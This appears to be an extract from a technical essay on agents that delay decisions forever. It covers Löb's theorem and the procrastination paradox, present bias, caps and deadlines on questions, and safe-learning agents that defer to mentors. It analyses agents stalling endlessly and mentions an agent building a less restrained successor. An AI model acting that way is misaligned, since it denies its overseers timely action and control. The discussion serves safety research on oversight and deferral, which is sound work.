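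The agent has now proved *A*, so it waits. Since nothing has changed by the next step, the same proof works again. Lines 1 to 3 follow from the agent's program and its goal. Line 4 adds the assumption that the agent can trust a later version of itself that uses the same system.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

Line 4 is much stronger than it looks. By Löb's theorem, as stated in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a consistent system can prove "if *A* is provable, then *A*" only if it can prove *A*. An agent that accepts line 4 can therefore prove *A* without considering the button.

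The proof of Löb's theorem starts from a sentence *L* that *T* can show to be equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. *T* can then reason as follows:

1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves the equivalent statement "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*".
2. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical.
3. Combining these, if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *A*.
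4. By the trust assumption, if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true.
5. So if *T* proves *L*, then *A* is true. This is what *L* states, so *T* has just proved *L*.
6. Therefore *A*.

This reasoning works for any sentence *A*. If the agent extends the trust assumption to every sentence, *A* can be "0 = 1", and the system is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent could also prove that its new default policy was the worst of all possible policies.

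An agent that reasons in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, avoids the problem because ZFC leaves the assumption out. The agent can't prove line 4, so it finds no proof that waiting is safe and presses the button immediately. But it also can't approve a harmless change to its own program if the argument for safety depends on trusting the new version's proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle*.

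Too little trust can also cause delay. Weaver describes a machine that may take an action only after verifying a certain statement. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine can't infer that what the assistant has proved is true, so it has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though the report already establishes that the check will succeed. In a second example, the machine has a short proof that the required proof exists, but the required proof is too long to carry out, so the machine never acts. Too little trust delays an agent that waits by default and needs a reason to act, whereas too much trust delays one that acts unless it has a reason to wait.

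Designers could allow the machine to act on a proof that a proof exists. According to Weaver, this solves both examples but not some others, such as a machine that can show that each case of a general rule is provable but can't prove the rule itself. Weaver proposes adding a weaker notion than truth, called assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't infer in general that assertible statements are true. Fallenstein and Soares observe that any solution to the Löbian obstacle must also avoid bringing back the procrastination paradox.

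### Trust with limits

The simplest partial remedy uses a finite chain of systems. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each later system be the previous one plus the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can trust a successor using *T*₆, which can trust one using *T*₅, and so on down to *T*₀. In the button problem, the agent can wait at most seven times, because at *T*₀ it has no weaker system to rely on and presses the button. The same limit applies to useful changes, so this argument lets the agent approve only seven new versions of itself.

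Fallenstein and Soares consider a different approach more promising, in which an agent trusts later systems only about claims that one finite observation could refute if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a claim, provided that a computation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time. "The button will eventually be pressed" isn't, because however many steps pass without a press, one might still come later. An agent with this kind of trust can approve a successor based on its claim that it will avoid a disaster, without trusting its claim that it will eventually do the task.

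*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) shows how to build such a sequence. System *T*ₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom, which states that if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent. For any particular *n*, a mechanical check confirms the condition, so each system can prove that the next is consistent. This is enough for limited trust, because if the next system had proved that a disaster never happens, but one would happen on day 400, the disaster would be a checkable counterexample and that system would contradict itself. An earlier chain by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff allowed each system to trust everything the next one proved, but its systems, though consistent, proved some false statements.

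Discounting can make limited trust enough for goals about total utility. Suppose an agent can receive at most 1 unit of utility at each step and gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the one before. Its total can't exceed 10, and everything after step 50 adds at most about 0.05. So if one plan is worse than another, the agent can establish this from a finite number of steps. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent justify an unlimited series of new versions. In the button problem, the same discount makes pressing one step later worth at most 0.9, compared with 1 for pressing now, so waiting is no longer as good. Discounting makes the agent care about delay, which it didn't under the original goal.

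### Agents that do not reason by proof

Few practical agents check a formal proof before every action. *New report* (2015), MIRI's introduction to a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that reason about smarter successors, concedes that real agents probably won't base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It argues that proofs were still the best available formal model of how to reason about a successor too capable to predict in detail.

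There is evidence that the paradox doesn't depend on proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a logic that uses probabilities instead, partly to get round the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox recurs there in almost the same form. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let *q*ₜ be the probability that the agent assigns at step *t* to pressing the button then or later. If it doesn't press at step *t*, consistency requires only that

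$$q_t = q_{t+1}$$

An agent that assigns a probability of 1 at every step satisfies this equation even if it never presses the button. Each belief agrees with the next, and no finite number of steps proves any of them wrong.

Many formal accounts of belief are also vulnerable, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses only a few properties of provability, and these accounts give belief the same properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper also offers two alternatives that avoid the problem. Limited computing power isn't a reliable protection either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded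 Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

An agent's trust in its future self can be weaker and still be useful. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. If it learns that it will later consider a statement more than 95 per cent likely, it now gives the statement a probability of at least roughly 0.95, even if it previously thought the statement unlikely. It can still doubt its later belief about a paradoxical sentence that refers to that belief. The result is about beliefs rather than actions, so an agent built this way would also need a rule that made it press the button.

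In practice, the paradox arises only if an agent loses nothing by delaying, faces the same choice indefinitely and trusts its later self to finish the task. Small departures from these conditions can end the delay. For example, an agent with a 1 per cent chance each day of pressing the button by accident would press it after 100 days on average. Even so, proof-based trust may become more relevant to real systems. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying systems to attach a proof to every change.

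### When tomorrow always looks easier

An agent may postpone a task because it gives the present extra weight. Suppose the steward has chosen a programme, but starting it takes a day of unpleasant work, which the steward counts as a loss of 5. Each day's delay loses 2 of the collection's value. The steward counts today's losses in full and later losses at half weight. Starting today means a loss of 5. Starting tomorrow means a loss of 5 for the work and 2 for the delay, but at half weight the total is only 3.5, so the steward plans to start tomorrow. The next day the comparison is the same, so it postpones again.

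A month earlier the steward would have chosen differently, because it would have counted both dates at half weight and preferred the first day to the second. Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, describe such reversals using *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight of future events falls steeply over the first few days and more gently after that. Before dinner, people can see that they should wash the dishes straight away, but afterwards they leave them until the food has hardened. With a constant discount rate, an agent's preference between two dates doesn't change as they get closer.

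Present bias causes endless delay only when the agent also mispredicts its own behaviour. A steward that knew its later selves would share its bias could work out how long a delay to expect. It would accept a delay of two days, which it values at 4.5 (half of 9), but not one of three days, which it values at 5.5. If it expected to wait three days, it would start today, so it would delay by at most two days. The naive steward always believes it will start tomorrow, and after 30 days it has lost 60. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin analysed both kinds of agent in 1999, and assumed that the naive one never learns from its broken plans.

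Christensen and Murooka ask why such an agent doesn't learn. In their model, an agent is unsure whether its future selves will be patient. In each period it can do only one of three things: find out for certain, work on the task or do nothing. It keeps its initial belief unless it chooses to learn. A time-consistent agent always learns when learning is beneficial, but one with changing preferences may put learning off for ever, even if learning is free, and then never finish the task.

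An agent may avoid free learning because it changes what the agent does next. Suppose an agent divides the value of anything *t* days away by 1 + *t*, and a task loses 5 units of value on the day it is done and gains 8 a day later. Doing the task tomorrow is worth 0.17, and doing it the day after is worth 0.33. If learning today would lead the agent to do the task tomorrow, while learning tomorrow would lead it to do the task a day later, it prefers to learn tomorrow. The steward that counts everything after today at half weight has no such reason to avoid free learning, because it prefers the earlier of two future dates.

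A present-biased steward could put off a difficult conversation with a trustee about values as easily as it puts off the scanning. It might also learn the wrong things. Christensen and Murooka find that an agent unsure about both its self-control and its ability may choose to investigate the one it would have been better off ignoring, and not the other.

Christensen and Murooka also find that an agent would not put off free learning if it could bind its future actions. Heath and Anderson emphasise outside support, because people with good self-control often arrange their lives so that they rarely need willpower. About 15 to 20 per cent of adults describe themselves as chronic procrastinators, fewer than research on discounting might suggest. An artificial agent would have present bias only if its design or training gave the present this extra weight, and a constant discount rate would remove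 it. An enforced deadline could also end the delay.

### When every answer reveals another question

An agent can also keep deliberating because it keeps finding new things to be unsure about. London and Mohseni's result on refining options gives an agent no reason to stop if thinking carries no penalty, and their result with a fixed penalty assumes that the benefit of further refinement falls to zero. Without that assumption, refinement could go on indefinitely.

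An agent can postpone for ever even when the gains from deliberating shrink, if the losses shrink with them. Suppose successive refinements gain 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and lose 4, 2, 1 and so on. Each refinement gains more than it loses, so an agent that considers them one at a time never stops, although all of them together would gain only 20 and lose only 8. The agent would stop if it counted a minimum amount of lost time for each refinement.

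If each refinement carries such a minimum loss and the agent's values have an upper limit, a coherent agent can't expect every refinement in an endless series to be worthwhile. It can still keep deliberating for ever if each new distinction surprises it. For example, the trustees might persuade the steward that the founder cared about the contents, and then mention that some readers came for the text and others for the handwritten notes in the margins. If no single scanning method could capture both, the steward would again not know which of two programmes to choose.

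Suppose that whenever the steward reaches a lead of 3, such a discovery returns it to even odds between two programmes, one worth 100 and the other 0. Each round of questions loses the steward 12.8 on average. At every new tie, continuing is worth 79.9 by the earlier calculation and committing is worth 50, so the steward starts another round. After eight rounds it has lost 102.4 on average, more than the better programme is worth. The steward's mistake is to assume at each tie that it will be the last, though it is right to ignore its past losses.

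If *r* is the probability that a round ends in another tie, the value of continuing until a lead of 3 survives is

$$X = 92.7 - \frac{12.8}{1-r}$$

This is 79.9 when *r* is 0 and 67.1 when *r* is 0.5. It falls below 50 when *r* is more than about 0.7, and the steward then does better to commit at even odds than to follow this rule. New distinctions alone therefore do not justify stopping, but the steward has to estimate how often they will appear.

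An agent can keep tracing the consequences of an action as endlessly as it can divide the action into finer options. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) discuss the risk of decision paralysis when even everyday choices may affect the distant future in unforeseeable ways. In their subtitle, they describe the remedy as a way to "get away with ignoring what matters most". The steward, for example, might consider only what the founder wanted for the books and ignore how scanning them might affect scholarship in a thousand years.

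### Forecasts of clarity that keep failing

An agent may also keep waiting because it always expects the matter to become clear soon, however often it has been wrong. Suppose the trustees have no more to offer, but an archivist is searching the founder's papers for a letter that would settle the question. The steward thinks the two interpretations are equally likely, so committing now is worth 50, and finding the letter would raise this to 100. Each month of waiting loses 2. If the steward gives the search a one-half chance of success each month, waiting another month has an expected gain of 25, far more than the loss.

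If no letter exists, how long the steward waits depends on what it is willing to learn from each failure.

| Steward's initial belief about the monthly chance of success | Failed months before it commits | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly one half | Never commits | Grows without limit |
| Equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 | 23 | 46 |
| Either one half or zero, with equal probability | 4 | 8 |

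In the second row, the probability of success next month after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2), so another month is worth 50/(*n* + 2), which falls to 2 after 23 failures. In the third row, each failure halves the odds that the search can succeed, and after four failures another month is worth only about 1.5. The steward stops much sooner there because it seriously considered from the start that no letter might ever turn up.

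The steward in the first row can keep postponing even if it considers some of its evidence. It may treat each failure as an exception because the source of the expected clarity keeps changing. This month it is waiting for the archivist, next month for a retired trustee to return from abroad, and the month after for a second look at the founder's will. No single forecast has failed often enough to look unreliable. An agent that starts each task without a record of its earlier attempts could make the same mistake with a single source.

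A steward that kept one record of all such forecasts would see the pattern. If each forecast had an independent one-half chance of coming true, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 1 in 1,024. A steward with that record should lower its estimate for the next source, even if it has never tried that source.

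## Deadlines and limits on questions

An agent that keeps wrongly predicting when its values will become clear can't rely on those predictions to decide when to stop deliberating. Its overseers can instead set a limit at the start that applies regardless of what the agent later expects. The limit may be a fixed number of questions, a maximum number with permission to stop sooner, or a date.

### A fixed number and a cap

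As the comparison with Wald's test showed, a steward that must decide in advance how many trustees to ask, and then follow the majority, does best with five. The table omits even numbers because the last answer could at most turn a majority into a tie.

| Trustees | Probability of the right choice | Net value if the steward asks them all | Net value if it stops once the majority is certain | Net value of the best rule with this maximum |
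|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 78.3 |

The probabilities apply to a steward that follows the majority. With a cap of five, three answers on the same side make the majority certain, so the steward can stop there. It then asks 3.9 questions on average, and the net value rises from 73.7 to 75.9. No other rule limited to five questions does better. With a cap of seven, waiting for a certain majority wastes questions. After three answers to none, the steward already has the lead of 3 at which it should commit, but the majority isn't certain until a fourth trustee agrees. The best rule with a cap of 15 is worth 79.5, close to the 79.9 possible with no cap.

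The best fixed number also depends on how reliable the trustees are. It is five if they are right 70 per cent of the time, but three if they are right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, further answers add too little, and at 90 per cent, three are nearly enough to settle the matter. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a system of language models that label patient interactions safe, unsafe or in need of human review. If each model takes a majority vote over *n* samples, its chance of error is at most

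$$2e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

where Δ measures how clear-cut the hardest case is. To guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent, a designer would need 67 samples if Δ is 0.4 but 1,060 if it is 0.1, and would have to know Δ beforehand. Adapting the number of samples to each case removes this requirement.

With a cap of five, the steward gives up 4.0 compared with the best adaptive rule, but its overseers know that asking questions will never lose more than 10. The adaptive rule sets no maximum on that loss. The overseers can also count the steward's letters to check that it has kept to the cap. To check that it had followed the adaptive rule, they would have to record every answer and agree on the trustees' reliability, the value of the right choice and the loss from each question.

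A cap also protects the overseers from a steward that misjudges the value of waiting. Suppose the steward wrongly believed that each answer reduced the net value by only 0.02 instead of 2. Without a cap, it would wait for a lead of 9, ask about 22 questions and finish with a net value of 55.0. With a cap of five questions, it would finish with 75.9. If the overseers can't tell whether their steward makes this mistake, the cap is worth imposing when they put the chance above about 16 per cent. The cap doesn't stop a steward from committing on the first answer, which would require a minimum number of questions.

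### How the threshold falls as a deadline nears

The steward can find the best rule under a limit by reasoning backwards. With no questions left, it has to commit, so it knows what each lead is worth. It can then work out whether to ask another question when it has one left, then when it has two left, and so on.

| Questions left | Value of asking at a lead of 1 (committing is worth 70.0) | Value of asking at a lead of 2 (committing is worth 84.48) | Commit at a lead of |
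|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0 | 82.48 | 1 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 82.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 75.6 | 84.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 77.9 | 85.34 | 3 |
| No limit | 81.9 | 86.79 | 3 |

With three or more questions left, the steward should wait for a lead of 3, as it would without a deadline. It should accept a lead of 2 when it has two questions left, and a lead of 1 when it has one. The threshold never exceeds the number of questions left, because the remaining questions can't reverse a lead equal to their number.

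Late commitments are therefore less reliable. A steward that commits early is right with probability 0.927, but one that commits after its last question may be right with probability only 0.70. Fudenberg and colleagues explained a similar decline in accuracy by supposing that an agent gradually learns how little is at stake. Here the stakes stay the same, and the threshold falls only because time is running out.

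Outside events set many deadlines. For example, a rival may act first. A deadline differs from a limit on questions because the steward can write to several trustees at once. Suppose each question's loss of 2 is half for the trustee's time and half for a week's decay while the steward waits for the reply. With one week left, the steward could write to 11 trustees together. Their majority would be right with probability 0.922, and after a total loss of 12 the net value would be 80.2. This is slightly better than asking one trustee at a time, although the steward can no longer stop partway.

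With a deadline, the steward also risks getting replies too late. If only two trustees answer in time, the steward is no more likely to choose correctly than if only one had.

### What to do when time runs out

A limit needs a *default*, which is what the agent does if it reaches the limit before settling on an interpretation. The default could be to act on the most likely interpretation, do nothing, or hand the choice to a human.

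Suppose the steward insists on a lead of 3 but may ask only five questions. In 40 per cent of cases, it will have a lead of only 1 after the fifth question. Suppose also that it can leave the books in ordinary storage, which is worth 40 under either reading, or pass the decision to a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, in which case 5 is subtracted for taking up that person's attention.

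| Default | Value when questions run out | Net value of the whole rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier reading | 70 | 75.2 |
| Leave the books in storage | 40 | 63.3 |
| Hand the choice to the person | 85 | 81.1 |

Following the more likely reading works well here because choosing the wrong programme is worth 0. If the wrong programme lost 100 instead, acting on a probability of 0.70 would be worth only 40, the same as storage. With any larger loss, storage would be the better default.

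Doing nothing is a safe default only if the situation can wait. It also leaves the agent without evidence about what acting would have achieved. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, examine an agent that has nobody to ask. It must repeatedly choose between abstaining, which always yields 0, and committing, which yields at most 1 but may be arbitrarily harmful. They assume that similar cases have similar outcomes and that committing is beneficial in the most familiar case. They prove that an agent that always commits in its first case, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss.

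They also show that if every case is far from anything familiar, the agent can't find out safely whether committing is good, and no rule guarantees that its average loss will shrink to zero. Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops wherever the evidence shows that committing is harmful. When the cases come from a fixed distribution, its average loss approaches zero.

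In the steward's example, handing the choice to a human has the highest value, and it would be worth 85 on the first day too, more than any rule for questioning the trustees. The steward should therefore keep the human in reserve only if that person's time is scarce, since the reserve rule calls on them in 40 per cent of cases rather than every case.

The person's accuracy may also change. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that most work on deferring to experts assumes fixed reliability, although fatigue and cognitive biases make it fluctuate. Their system uses an expert's recent record to decide which cases to pass on. It adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time in the morning may do much worse if many deadlines expire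 on the same afternoon. The reviewer may also fail to reply, so this default needs a fallback.

### What makes a deadline hold

When the deadline arrives, extending it will often look worthwhile. At a lead of 1, the steward and its overseers would both expect to gain 11.9 by dropping the deadline. If the steward asked two more questions and still had a lead of 1, they would expect the same gain again. But if the overseers set the deadline because they distrusted the steward's estimates, its estimate that more time would be valuable is a poor reason to extend the deadline.

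The possibility of an extension weakens a deadline before the deadline arrives. With a lead of 1, one question left and no chance of an extension, the steward should commit. If it thinks it may get two more questions should the next answer produce a tie, asking becomes better than committing once the probability of that extension exceeds about 26 per cent. An overseer who grants one extension in three has therefore in effect set a later deadline.

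A deadline is easier to keep when the default is good. If the steward must put the books in storage when time runs out, dropping the deadline at a lead of 1 gains 41.9, so everyone will want more time. Nobody gains by waiting if the choice instead passes to the person who is right 90 per cent of the time. A deliberately unpleasant default may encourage the steward to decide early, but if the steward doesn't, it increases the pressure for an extension.

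Some deadlines hold because nobody involved can move them. The scanning firm's offer may expire, or the founder's will may transfer the endowment to another library after a year. Overseers can make their own deadlines similarly firm by having the default take effect automatically, or by leaving extensions to someone who neither runs the inquiry nor benefits from prolonging it. They could also set the grounds for an extension beforehand, for example by allowing one extra month if a named trustee is due back within that month.

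A rigid deadline can also make the agent act before it has the evidence it needs. For example, the archivist might find the founder's letter a day after the firm has cut the first binding. An automatic default is therefore safest when the agent can still reverse it.

### Agents that ask less and less often

The steward makes one large decision, but many agents face a long series of them, and no single deadline for questions would suit every decision. Researchers have designed algorithms that ask for help only in unfamiliar situations. Such an agent may never stop asking, but it asks less often as it learns.

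Kosoy explains why an agent may need this help in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Suppose one action yields a reward of 1 at every step, while another leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, and any method that does well in one world does badly in the other. Learning theorists measure such failures by *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent gets than a reference such as the best possible policy or a human mentor.

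Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The theorem also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best long-term action.

The agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still takes seriously and delegates to the advisor if, under any of them, the advisor would never take that action. If the steward worked this way with a conservator as its advisor, it would treat a book itself only if the conservator might do the same under every remaining hypothesis. It would discard hypotheses that had become very improbable, so it would have fewer to check over time.

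The bounds depend on how far ahead the agent plans. If each step has a weight of γ relative to the one before, the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Its average regret per step is at most of order (1 − γ)^{1/4}, and with high probability it delegates at most on the order of (1 − γ)^{−1/4} times. If the agent planned 10,000 times further ahead, the first bound would fall to a tenth and the second would rise only tenfold. Both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to a particular γ. Delegating every time would not guarantee low regret, because the advisor only has to be safe and might otherwise choose at random.

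That agent knows its reward function and is uncertain only about the world and the advisor. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier version, closer to the case of an agent uncertain about its values, in which only the advisor knows the reward function. That version needed a much better advisor. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the advisor had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other action. An advisor who merely avoids disasters isn't enough, because an agent that learns its values from someone's behaviour needs that behaviour to reveal them.

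*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses, as long as the agent can list them and the list includes the truth about the world and the mentor. The agent takes its most probable world-models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It then picks one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. If the mentor would do better under these two models than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers when its worst case is zero.

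At a lead of 3, the steward gives the leading reading a probability of 0.927. If β were 0.9, that reading alone would cover enough of its belief, so the steward would act. If β were 0.95, it would have to consider both readings, and since either programme would be worth 0 in the worst case, it would defer until the lead reached 4.

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. Their safety result concerns unprecedented events, including ones the designers never thought to describe. For an event *E* that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent is the first to cause it is at most

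$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here *w*(μ) is the initial probability of the true world-model. The factor *c_E* is the relative weight of an alternative model that matches the true one until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, the agent can't rule this model out, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will take it into account. If the denominator were 0.001, β would have to be 0.99999 to keep the probability below 1 per cent.

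In a successor with definite rates, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. Once it regularly receives high rewards, it expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random times to learn, with probability *t*^{−1/3} at step *t*.

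The expected number of steps on which its expected value falls that low is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

however long the agent runs. The handovers for learning take up a number of steps of order *T*^{2/3} log *T* in the first *T*, and the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only slightly more than *T*^{2/3} of them. These rates can be slow in practice. The handovers last longer as time goes on, and with γ at 0.9 the mentors would still control nearly a fifth of the steps around step 1,000,000, and about 3 per cent around step 1,000,000,000.

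If *L* is large enough, this agent never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles both the required *L* and the bound on safety handovers. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer could run the agent exactly, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

Approximations make the decision to defer less certain. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that an approximate agent makes the same decision as the ideal one if the ideal agent's expected value differs from the threshold by more than (*L* + 1)*b* + ζ, where *b* bounds the approximate agent's prediction error and ζ bounds its planning error. If *L* is 99 and *b* is 0.01, the prediction error alone requires a margin of 1, which is the full range of real rewards. The designer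 can raise the threshold to compensate, but the agent will then ask more often.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between situations instead of beliefs about the world. The agent's payoff in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. They assume that an action a mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

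This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides situations into many small regions, where an answer about one gives no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions, and the small risks accumulate. An agent that makes 500 mistakes, each with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding one.

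But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the rate of asking both fall to zero as the time horizon grows. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, and asks the mentor when the present situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the predicted action. It also asks occasionally at random.

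*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose actions permanently change which situations they meet later. It compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and chooses its own actions, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best afterwards. The agent's total regret and number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps, but only slightly so when it takes many dimensions to describe a situation. The following figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they indicate only how the number of requests scales.

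| Dimensions | Requests in 1,000,000 steps, 2024 algorithm | Requests in 1,000,000 steps, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

Plaut and colleagues say the 2025 algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. Recognising an unfamiliar situation is an unsolved problem.

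None of these guarantees would correct a mentor's misunderstanding of the founder. The agents avoid traps or disasters that the mentor avoids, and most of the performance bounds compare them with the mentor. A steward trained by a conservator who cared only about bindings could end up rarely asking for help and still preserve the wrong thing.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a period of deliberation for all of humanity. *Long reflection*, a wiki entry last edited in 2022, describes it as a time for people to work out what is valuable, after they have reduced the risk of extinction and similar disasters to an acceptable level and before they use the universe's resources in ways that may be irreversible. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

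Such a delay makes sense only if the risk of a final disaster is very low. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 each year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection. If it were 1 in a million each year, the chance of survival would be 99 per cent over 10,000 years, but 37 per cent over a million years.

Critics doubt that humanity could separate safety from reflection in this way. A version of the *Long reflection* entry notes the objection that reducing the risk involves trade-offs with keeping moral options open, so neither stage can simply come first. Stocker (2020) argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people could hardly remove the great risks without making consequential decisions. Stocker also questions whether they could sustain the period for 10,000 years without harm, and whether moral philosophy can make progress cut off from ordinary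 life.

Ord describes the aim as a final answer about the best kind of future or, failing that, the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection. If they could not converge, they would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views. This default has no deadline, so people who still disagreed after 5,000 years would have to decide whether they had reached the limits of reason or needed another 5,000 years of reflection.

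The economist Robin Hanson objects that the Long Reflection might never end. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require coordination strong enough to be called "world government". People would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it.

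The chance of ending the reflection depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose 20 groups each have an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing that it should end. A majority would almost certainly agree, but the chance of unanimity would be only 12 per cent. If people grew fonder of the reflection as it went on, that chance would fall further with every vote.

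## Limits on computation

An agent with nobody left to ask can still think. The steward may have read every letter the founder wrote without working out what they together imply about cutting up the books. Thinking adds no new evidence, and the paper keeps decaying in the meantime, so the steward needs a rule for when to stop thinking as well as one for when to stop asking.

### Why Good's theorem leaves out thinking

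Good's theorem concerns answers that an agent can't yet predict, but an ideal Bayesian agent can predict the result of any calculation. The laws of probability require it to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, an assumption philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Once it had read the founder's letters, it would know all their implications, so further thought would be worth nothing.

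*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a complaint that Savage made about this assumption in 1967. To comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

Lipman treats the result of a calculation as an unknown fact. The agent considers several results possible, although all but one are logically impossible, and thinking eliminates some of them. For example, suppose an agent can either take $100 or accept a bet that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime. If it considers the two cases equally likely, the bet is also worth $100 on average. If it tests the number first, it can expect $150, so the test is worth $50 before costs.

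Good's argument then applies to thinking too, provided the agent can't predict which way further thought will move its beliefs. The language models that He and colleagues tested didn't meet this condition, because their reasoning tended to push them further the way they already leaned.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of a computation* in work that *Learning to select computations* builds on. It is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues as well as possible, minus the expected cost of all the computations involved. For a computation *c* and present beliefs *b*,

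$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = E\big[\max_a U(a \mid b_{\text{final}})\big] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - E[\text{total cost}]$$

The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

Hay and colleagues turn this definition into a model. The agent has several options of unknown value and a list of computations, each of which has an uncertain result and reduces the agent's utility by a fixed amount. The agent can choose its next computation based on the results so far, and when it stops, it takes the option with the highest expected value. The steward's problem with the trustees has the same form, so the earlier results apply here too, including the limit that perfect information places on the average number of steps.

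In the model, the best computation can also depend on an option it isn't about. In one example, the first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and the second either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. The agent can find out either value exactly, but each time it does, 0.2 is subtracted from the value it ends up with. If a third option is worth 0 for certain, the agent does better on average to examine the first option before the second (1.05 against 1.01 after the subtractions). If the third option is worth 1, it does better to start with the second (1.20 against 1.14). An agent therefore can't decide what to think about by scoring each option in isolation.

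Calculating the exact value of a computation usually takes too much computing, so programs approximate it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used the one-step rule, which values each step of a game-playing program's search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general. Their program still soundly beat a standard one that judged positions in the same way at the board game Othello, while examining significantly fewer positions.

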